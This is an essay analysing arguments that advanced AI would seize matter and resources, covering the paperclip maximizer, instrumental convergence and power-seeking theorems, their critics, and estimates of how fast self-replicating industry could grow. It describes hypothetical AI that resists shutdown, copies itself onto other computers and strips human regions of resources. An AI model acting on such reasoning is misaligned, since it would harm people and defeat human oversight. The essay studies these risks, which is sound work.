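# Would Advanced Minds Convert the Matter Around Them, and Would All of Them?

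## The claim and its parts

Several writers on artificial intelligence and the far future have argued that a sufficiently capable mind would soon rebuild its surroundings to suit itself. In this debate, a mind is any system that thinks and has goals or preferences, whether or not it is conscious. Soil and rock contain silicon, iron and aluminium, which could go into processors and machinery. Seawater contains hydrogen, a possible fusion fuel, and could carry away waste heat. The planets hold far more building material than anyone has ever used, and collectors in space could catch the Sun's light, almost all of which misses the planets. These writers argue that a mind with the right technology would use all of this, because matter and energy help with nearly any goal.

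People, animals and forests are also made of matter that an advanced mind could use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources". Such a mind could also kill everyone indirectly, by placing enough solar collectors around the Sun to leave the Earth dark and frozen.

The claim is usually about a superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Companies and the scientific community can do things no single person can, but Bostrom thought they were too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

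Critics reply that only certain kinds of minds would behave this way. Some of the disagreement is real, but the two sides are sometimes arguing about different versions of the claim.

### From self-reproducing machines to paperclips

The engineering side of the idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century, he wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and he hoped to get them by letting simpler machines reproduce and evolve.

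His design has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit that coordinates the two, and a tape that carries an encoded description of some machine. The building unit reads the tape as instructions and assembles the machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. If the tape describes the apparatus itself, the apparatus produces a second one with its own tape, which can then repeat the process. Because the tape is copied as well as read as instructions, the description need not contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on without end.

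Von Neumann imagined his machine floating among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and he set aside fuel, energy and repairs. Before his death in 1957 he completed a detailed design for only one version, a pattern on a grid of squares in which a single machine and its tape take up about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran even a simplified form of it on a computer for another forty years. He showed that a machine can copy itself without logical contradiction, but he left others to work out whether one could do it starting from dirt and sunlight, and how fast.

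By the 1990s, the self-copying machines in such accounts had minds. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1995) described superintelligent descendants of humans and companies, which he called Exes, leaving Earth so they could grow without legal limits. From a distance, their spread would look like "a wavefront that converts raw inanimate matter into mechanisms for further expansion". Behind the front, computation would gradually replace physical activity, until the region they occupied became a bubble of thought growing at nearly the speed of light. Earth would be converted too, and its robot defenders would be unable to prevent it.

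Moravec presented this as mostly good news. The bubble would record what it consumed in such detail that people, and entire alien biospheres, could continue inside it as simulations without noticing any change. He calculated that the matter of one human body could in principle store 10^45 bits, enough for the efficiently encoded biospheres of a thousand galaxies. He expected the expansion because Exes would compete, and one that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten". This argument is about which Exes survive, so it could be sound even if most of them would have preferred to stay small.

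The inventor Ray Kurzweil was even more optimistic. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), he said that humans would eventually saturate the matter and energy in their part of the universe with intelligence, and that all the "dumb matter and energy around us will wake up". His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) listed "The Universe Wakes Up" as the last of six epochs of history. In his version, the intelligence that spreads is our own, and it takes over "dumb" matter that cannot be harmed.

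Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the same physical picture as a warning, with an AI doing the converting. He considered an AI that controls molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds with individual atoms and can copy itself. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to fit its target, which would kill humans unless its target specifically accounted for them. The AI would not need to be hostile, because, in Yudkowsky's often-quoted words, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

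The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value by its own measure, which here is the number of paperclips. In Bostrom's 2003 version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake designing the goal system of a superintelligence, which then turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Marvin Minsky gave a similar example, in which a machine seizes the Earth's resources to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

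An entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, credits the first mention to a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky. The entry is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* because many readers had drawn a lesson that Yudkowsky did not intend. They pictured someone ordering paperclips and getting too many. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose builders aim at some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to any human, such as making a great number of tiny molecular squiggles. More careful wording might prevent the first accident but not the second. Both the goal and the power are assumptions of the story, which only works out what would follow from them, so it is not evidence that anyone will build such an AI.

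### Goals, and what follows from them

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Many people have filing a tax return, one of Bostrom's examples, as an instrumental goal, but presumably no one has it as a final goal. The paperclip maximizer wants paperclips as a final goal and iron ore as an instrumental one.

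The rest of the argument depends mostly on two theses named in Bostrom's 2012 paper. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating more digits of pi. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent can plan well in pursuit of any end.

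An obvious objection is that a sufficiently clever mind would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. Bostrom answers that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty grasps such truths, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. Bostrom's answer works, partly because he defines intelligence so narrowly. It leaves open whether the methods people actually use to produce good planners also tend to produce moral understanding. Bostrom is also explicit that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. The thesis gives no estimate of how often each combination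 of intelligence and goal would occur.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals. Bostrom named five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. The last would lead agents to convert matter, and other writers have since given it a mathematical form. Bostrom thought that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to seek resources without limit. He made exceptions for agents that can't easily gather and use resources, which may find the effort not worthwhile, and for latecomers, which may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

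Statements of the thesis differ in how many agents they cover, and the difference is easy to miss. Bostrom introduces the thesis as a claim about "almost any intelligent agent", but his formal statement a few lines later covers "many intelligent agents". He reports that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in earlier papers, argued for something similar about *all* advanced AI systems.

### Could, would have reason to, would

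In an imaginary town beside a dry forest, every adult owns matches and could burn the forest down. Quite a few would profit, because cleared land sells for more than woodland. Hardly anyone lights a fire, since some residents love the forest, others fear prison, and others own houses downwind. The number of residents with matches would be a poor predictor of fires, and the number who stand to gain would not be much better. Yet even if 999 residents out of 1,000 were harmless, the forest would still burn if the remaining one were an arsonist and the town had no fire brigade, and we could infer nothing about the typical resident from that fire.

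Arguments about minds and matter involve three separate questions. Whether a mind *could* convert a planet is a question for physics and engineering, and von Neumann's design is relevant to it. Whether a mind would *have a reason to* depends on its goals and on what else it could do with its time. Whether it *would* remains open even if it could and had a reason to, because other reasons might outweigh that one.

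In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology within its reach. It might have no use for the technology, or too little use to justify developing it. It might have a final goal that forbids it, or have bound itself by an earlier commitment. It might fear that the technology would make its internal order less stable. Most of these would be equally good reasons to leave a planet alone. A more intelligent agent is more likely, as Bostrom says, to notice that resources would be useful, but noticing this does not remove its reasons for leaving them alone.

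The parts of the claim are easy to confuse, even in a numbered list. Yudkowsky once listed the statements in his case and asked which of them the economist Bryan Caplan denied. The first, labeled the orthogonality thesis, combined several claims: that intelligence can serve any compact goal, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. (Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right motivates a person, at least somewhat, to do it.) Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and assumed that the other statements meant roughly the same thing, but they are much stronger. If one AI in ten were cruel and the other nine kind, AIs would not be automatically nice, yet intelligence might still be compatible with only a narrow range of goals.

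### Every mind, most minds, the minds people build, one mind

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky drew the space of possible minds as a sphere. All of humanity is a tiny dot in it. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that may be much smarter than us but that we would still recognise as people, and the region around the ellipse contains everything those minds might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains every other sort of mind. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia.

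Yudkowsky then estimated that there could be around two to the trillionth power minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, a number with some 300 billion digits. Each one could make false the claim that all of them do a certain thing, or make true the claim that at least one does. He advised against saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

The strongest version of the claim is that *every* capable mind would convert its surroundings. One counterexample refutes it, and a candidate is a mind that wants, above everything else, to move as little matter as possible. Such a mind may be pointless to build, but the idea is not contradictory.

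The same count makes it trivially true that *at least one* possible mind would expand, but that doesn't show that such a mind will ever exist. When people worry that one expanding mind would be enough, they mean a mind that somebody builds and nobody manages to contain. Yudkowsky described such a case, in which friendly AIs can neither protect humanity from a hostile one nor stop people from building more. He compared it to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually come up. He also thought that balance of abilities unlikely. An early superintelligence might well be able to stop people from building more AIs.

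A claim about *most* minds is harder to assess because it requires a way of counting them, and the space of possible minds does not come with a sensible one. Suppose that every string of up to a trillion bits described a mind. Slightly more than half of the strings would use the full trillion, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Counting every string equally would therefore mostly count the longest descriptions, but nobody builds a mind by picking one of those at random. Similarly, nearly all the books in a library are readable, even though nearly all strings of a million letters are gibberish, because authors wrote the books and librarians chose them.

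Human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds. This is a reason to doubt that a capable mind will resemble a human one by default, since something has to guide its builders towards that small part. How well they reach it depends on them and their methods. Bostrom thought in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about engineering, and it could turn out to be false for some minds, such as those that learn from human writing, even if the range of possible minds is as large as he thought.

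To predict what *the minds people are likely to build* will want, then, it is useful to look at how they come to exist. Bostrom suggests considering what the designers want and how competent they are or, if a digital mind is copied from a human brain, the motives of the person copied. If neither is possible, he suggests asking what an agent would have reason to do under any of a wide range of final goals. This last approach doesn't require knowing who the builders will be, and the case for expecting minds to take resources starts with it.

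## Why an indifferent agent would take resources

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that we could predict part of an agent's behaviour even if we knew only that it plans well and wants something. He thought that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. A builder may be able to remove a drive, but the system will have it if the builder never thinks about it.

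His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, is a robot that wants only to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because then it could play no more games. It will also try to break into other computers and copy itself onto them. It wants electricity and silicon, though nobody gave it that desire, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work). The robot has no reason of its own to care who gets hurt when it takes these resources.

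Bostrom thought a superintelligence without rivals could still have reason to keep acquiring resources. One objection is that people pile up wealth largely for status, and a lone superintelligence would have no one to impress, so it might want only enough computing power to run itself and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. Bostrom thought this underrated what resources could do and overrated the effort of getting them. The agent could turn spare matter into faster processors, backup copies or defences. Once it can build a spacecraft that copies itself, one successful probe gets it a large part of the reachable universe, so even a small benefit is worth the effort. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still mine other solar systems to work out better ways of arranging the planet and to guard it.

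Impatience might not stop it either. Suppose the agent discounts the future so steeply that iron it will own in 100 million years is worth almost nothing to it today. The same discount applies to the resources it would use to launch a probe shortly before then, so launching the probe is as worthwhile as ever.

All of this is plausible, but it omits how much an agent must care about a place to leave it alone.

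### A model of regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) present a simple mathematical model that gives an answer. They divide the universe into n regions, where region i has a state sᵢ. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends on its current state and that action.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions as it likes. Resources include tools and techniques as well as fuel and metal, and they determine what the agent can do. It can always halt without any, but it may need a rocket to affect a distant region. An action can use up resources, give them back or produce new ones.

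The agent judges a whole history by its last state, and it adds up the regions separately:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It then picks a strategy, meaning a full schedule of actions and allocations, that makes U as large as possible. It is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same number for every state the region could be in. This condition is strict, so an agent with even a faint preference for trees over ash is not indifferent to a forest.

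A *null action* produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns everything the agent put in, and at least one step returns something extra. If the agent doesn't have to put anything in, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Strictly, panels fit the definition only if making them and recovering the energy count as a single step. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave unused.

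By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its optimal strategies, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from region i. Adding the lunch to the agent's strategy changes nothing elsewhere, because the lunch uses only idle resources and returns them. The agent doesn't care what happens to region i, so its total utility stays the same. This is a weak result, since leaving the region alone may be just as good.

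Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every optimal strategy takes something from region i. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without using anything from region i. The condition is that a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for a plan b in the other regions with U(b) > u. A plan that takes nothing from region i is then not optimal, because it gets at most u from the other regions, and region i contributes the same utility whatever happens to it.

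Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference, which makes it the most important of the three. Let Δu be the difference in utility between the best and the worst state of region i, as the agent sees it. This is the most it could possibly care about what happens there. If

U(b) > u + Δu

then every optimal strategy still takes something from region i. Say the region is a valley, and the agent counts the valley at its best as worth 10 units more than the valley at its worst. With ore from the valley, it could gain 12 units elsewhere. Even if mining leaves the valley in the worst possible state, the agent comes out 2 units ahead. Its concern for the valley is real, but too small to protect it.

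"Takes something" could mean that the agent takes one bucket of ore. The three theorems don't show that it empties the valley, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn to an example to support that stronger claim.

### The Bit Universe

In their Bit Universe, every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. A 0 or a 1 is ordered, like unburnt fuel, and an X is disordered. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent gives every region a weight and wants the weighted total of 1s to be as high as possible.

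Take two regions with four bits each. Region h, where we can imagine people live, starts as 1100, and region g starts as 0000. The agent gives g a weight of 1 and h a weight of 0.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to get its energy from g. It burns two of the zeros there and turns the other two into 1s, for a total of 2. If it burns the four bits in h instead, it can turn all four zeros in g into 1s in five steps, for a total of 4. If it left even one bit of h unburned, it could reach only 3. So the agent burns all of h, leaving XXXX. It burns the two 1s there along with the two 0s because it counts 1s only in g.

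The four zeros in g matter because they give the agent a use for all the energy in h. If there were exactly five zeros, spread over two outside regions of equal weight, the agent could do equally well by sparing one bit in h and burning the leftover zero. So the general result is that the agent burns all the bits in a region it ignores, or all but one.

Now let the agent give h some weight.

| Weight on h | h starts as | h ends as | g ends as | Total utility |
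|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1100 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1100 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1100 | 11XX | 111X | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1100 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

At a weight of 0.25, the agent would prefer h to be full of 1s, but it still burns everything there. Theorem 3 predicts that it will take something from h, because Δu is 4 × 0.25 = 1, while the energy from h raises the total elsewhere by 2, from 2 to 4. At 0.75, Δu is 3 and the theorem no longer applies, but the agent still burns the two zeros in h because they are worth nothing to it. At 2, the agent burns most of g to fill h with 1s.

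The region h changes in every row. The agent strips h of resources if it is indifferent to the region, and remakes h if it cares about it. People in h who liked their mixture of 1s and 0s lose in every row, although people who wanted only 1s would be happy with the last one.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that it is unsurprising that an agent with no concern for us would treat us badly. He feels much the same about coffee beans, and he grinds them up every morning. Somebody, presumably the designers, also has to choose the weights, and they could give the human region a large one. In the model, resources would then flow towards us.

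The last row of the table supports Thorstad on the direction of flow. But a large weight does not make the agent prefer the states that the inhabitants prefer, and at a weight of 2 the agent overwrites both zeros. Designers would have to get right both how much the agent cares about the region and what it wants the region to be like, and great concern for the wrong states could be worse than mild concern. Thorstad also lists ways to make an agent resist terrible trades, such as a cap on its utility, aversion to risk or rules that forbid certain acts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not show that these would fail, because they modelled an agent that has none of them.

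### What the model assumes

The agent in the model is a perfect maximizer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real machine could be one, because it would have to be more or less omniscient. They expect that a powerful agent that only approximates a maximizer would strip the same regions if it could work out how. That seems right for an agent that tries to maximize something and falls short, but it is less clear that advanced agents will try to maximize anything.

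Omohundro argued that they would. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and fuel without ending up better off. A self-improving AI would look for such inconsistencies in its own preferences and fix them. By a theorem that goes back to von Neumann, an agent without these inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

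Bostrom was less concerned about the losses that inconsistency can cause. An agent loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs if nobody offers it bets that exploit them, and correcting them takes effort. Consistency also doesn't make an agent ambitious, since a perfectly consistent agent could have a utility function that gives its top score to the world exactly as it is.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions the idea that an intelligent agent would have one overriding goal. According to the paper, humans have no single utility function, and truly intelligent AI agents would have to be similarly flexible and opportunistic. That may be true, but an agent with many goals would still protect only the things those goals concern. A person with a hundred hobbies may still pave over an anthill if none of the hobbies involves ants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a different possible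 exception, agents that aim only for an adequate result.

The model also assumes that values are separable, so the agent can score each region on its own and add up the scores. This leaves out agents for whom one region's value depends on another, such as an astronomer who wants every region near an observatory to be dark. The model counts only the final state of the universe, so it also leaves out agents that care how they get a result, such as one that would refuse to steal even if the theft left no trace in that final state.

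Physical regions aren't separate either. Heat and dust cross any boundary we might draw, so an agent could ruin a region without wanting anything from it. This makes the real situation worse for the neighbours than in the model.

The model also leaves out other powerful agents, except as part of how a region responds to what the agent does. The agent stands outside the universe, so nothing can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule. If the people in region h could fight back, taking their resources would use up more of the agent's own and might no longer be a cheap lunch. If buying the resources were easier than seizing them, the agent would buy them. We would need a different model for two such agents racing for the same asteroid, and Bostrom admitted in 2012 that nobody fully understood how strategy between superintelligences would affect their reasons to expand.

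Finally, taking resources has to yield a net gain. Almost the only drawback included in the model is the resources used up in the taking. Its agent acts in every region at once, so it never has to decide what to do first, and it doesn't care how long anything takes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this AI to stop and hoard resources, because that would delay your milk.

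Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a net gain is very likely for agents in less of a hurry. A square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Space has far more energy, but the agent can take both. To argue that it would leave the Earth's share alone, one would have to show that taking it would use more resources than it yields. By the same figures, though, burning everything alive on that square metre would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so an agent seeking energy would mostly want the land and the sunlight that falls on it.

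### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argues that because some things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad splits this statement of instrumental convergence into separate claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), as he did in his 2024 paper. The first, Goal Realization, is that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. But people who fear for humanity need a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would pursue them so hard that success would permanently disempower humanity.

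Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even the first step in this chain needs work, because anyone who says that resources promote almost any goal must explain what promoting a goal is. Thorstad grants that resources are useful. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His wish to be paid every month is a kind of Goal Pursuit, but very few people try to rule the world, and most of us don't even find the prospect appealing.

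Theorem 3 fits the bank example well. It states exactly when an agent's other concerns are outweighed, and Thorstad's are too strong for the money in the vault to do that. So the theorem and Thorstad's claim about most agents can both be correct, provided that most agents have concerns that strong. He adds that an AI can be slightly misaligned, meaning that its goals differ a little from what we would want, without being dangerous. An example would be an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea.

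This is less reassuring if an agent has no concern for a region at all. Thorstad refrains from robbery because of his values, and an agent without them would not need malice to rob. Such an agent would pursue whatever was useful to it and brought a net gain. The dispute is therefore largely about how many agents would lack the relevant concerns, and two attempts to settle it by counting goals have had very different results.

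### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, a Markov decision process, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible over time.

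They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and when it is close to 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

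Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Having the second state available is useful whatever the agent turns out to want.

The theorem works by rearranging rewards. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in the one it prefers. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be distributed among shutdown and the two states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so an agent that cares about the long run avoids shutdown in four cases out of six. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result. If one choice offers a copy of every option that another offers, and perhaps more, then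 the first choice is better in at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the lower bound on the share of cases that avoid shutdown in one small example from half to three quarters.

This shows that an agent can avoid shutdown without anything like a human fear of death. Turner and colleagues then conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents.

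Thorstad first objects that this last step is only a conjecture. The proofs are about keeping options open, and "power" in them means only being well placed to get what one wants. That would also help an agent that wanted to save the whales.

His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so we could apparently make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would notice that these states are much alike, so their number is a poor guide to what it would choose. The number of states is then a poor guide to shutdown too. I think the objection succeeds against any attempt to use the count to forecast what agents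 will do, because the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, much as claims about most possible minds depend on how one counts descriptions.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging rewards tells us anything about the values an agent is likely to end up with. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives these two acts, he would be a robber, and if we added blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements would make him a criminal. But it isn't luck that he is not a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them. Training doesn't assign an AI's values that way either. Turner and colleagues had themselves left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

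Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and he still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, for example, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take up his time and might well fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up very little to get anything. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so we can't call its sacrifices small without assuming something about its desires.

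He then asks whether an agent with random desires, choosing among n acts, would choose a given act with a probability above 1/n. He finds such a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's present desires, and acts that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which cites instrumental convergence to support its own argument, concedes that the size of such biases is an open question.

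Gallow reaches a different result from Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly because they have different agents in mind. Gallow draws desires at random over complete ways the world could be, so his agent has preferences about every detail. It may well hate worlds in which it owns a mine, and it would be exactly indifferent to a whole region only by a fluke. Bostrom's sand-counting agent cares only about sand, so it treats a mine as a means to more counting. Decision theory doesn't settle which of these agents the minds that people build will resemble. Engineers usually give machines narrow tasks, which makes minds like the sand counter more likely. A mind that learns from human writing might have preferences about nearly everything, but they would be far from random.

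### When power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the earlier theorems assumed too much about agents' goals or circumstances, including that the universe is divided into regions, and he tries to assume less. His agent maximizes expected utility. We know only that it has final goals, not what they are, so any outcome is as likely as any other to be its favourite.

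In each situation, the agent can bring about certain *lotteries*, meaning assignments of probabilities to final outcomes. The more lotteries it can bring about, the more power it has. If situation A offers every lottery that B offers and some others, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose A. If A extends B in every direction, so that the agent could always shift a little probability towards an outcome it prefers, the agent will almost certainly choose A. Survival usually seems to extend an agent's options in this way, since a dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power might do so too, although Tarsney says that this requires quite a bit of idealization.

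Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might be offered a choice between vetoing one, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, and backing one, which gives it a probability of 1/2 and the rest 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from backing a favourite. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from backing. So neither option simply gives more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of *every* situation by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

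The difficulty largely disappears if an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer could do better, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Most agents with that opportunity would be tempted, unless they could already expect to do very well without such power or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what agents will do in a crowded world like ours, where seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. So the prediction is most useful for a superintelligence without serious rivals, the kind of agent Bostrom had in mind. Tarsney adds that even a small bias would be worrying, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power is already more than enough reason for concern.

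One agent can have more power without the others having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. But the atoms in a solar collector can't also be in a forest, and two agents with different plans for the same atoms can't both carry them out.

A conditional claim survives these objections. An agent will take from a region if it is a capable maximizer, places no value on what the region is like, can get more out of it than it puts in, and faces nobody who can stop it. Thorstad calls the part about indifference "plausible, but not especially novel", and neither Gallow nor Tarsney gives a reason to reject it. The critics have good reasons to doubt that most minds fit this description, and neither the orthogonality thesis nor a count of reward functions shows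 that the minds people build will fit it. Theorem 3 extends the claim to agents that care about us a little, if they have enough to gain elsewhere. How much they have to gain depends on both engineering and goals. An agent that mildly valued forests might well leave a planet alone if dismantling it took ten thousand years of hard work for a small return. It would have a much stronger reason to dismantle it if it only had to build one small machine that could do the rest by copying itself.

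## How fast self-replicating machinery could convert matter

Anything that builds more of itself grows exponentially for as long as its supplies last. Suppose a workshop can make every part of a second workshop in a year. There will be two workshops after one year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten. If a stock starts at size N₀ and grows at a steady rate g, its size after t years is

N(t) = N₀ e^(gt)

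and it doubles every 0.69/g years. The starting size makes surprisingly little difference, since someone who starts with a thousand workshops instead of one is only ten doublings ahead. Most of the growth also comes late. However large the stock becomes, about half of it appeared during the last doubling.

An AI can copy itself much faster than a workshop can, because copying a program takes no longer than copying a large file, but every running copy needs a computer. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* that a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, while a company that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to build millions of them. The copies could get more thinking out of the same processors by writing more efficient software, but to get more processors they would need mines, factories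 and power stations. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats this as a separate feedback loop, in which robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories that make chips for AIs, which then design better robots. How fast a mind could convert matter depends on this slower loop.

### An industry that makes more industry

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of the industrial loop in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He supposes that robots and AIs have replaced every worker but that nothing else about American industry has changed.

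His main evidence is a set of input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers buy ore, coal and electricity, machine builders buy steel, and mining companies buy machines. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. Together, the tables for 398 industries are a rough recipe for making more industry. If nobody consumes anything, and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

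x = Ax + Dx + gBx

x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the part that other industries use up as materials, Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment for growth. The *von Neumann growth rate* is the highest rate of growth that any mix of industries can sustain. It is named after the same von Neumann who designed the self-copying machine.

The calculation is easy if there is only one industry. Say each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and requires a dollar's worth of equipment. That leaves 50 cents a year to add to each dollar of equipment, so the growth rate, g, is 0.5 per year and the industry doubles in about 17 months.

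In Binder's model, robots and computers are manufactured like any other goods. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. A robot working nearly all the time in place of people who earn $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A server with eight processors could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, based on a mid-range estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

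If plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, the economy grows at a rate of 0.788 per year and doubles every 10 to 11 months. Machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would still double in a year and a half.

Binder then adds things that would slow growth. Each row of this table includes the costs in the rows above it.

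| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

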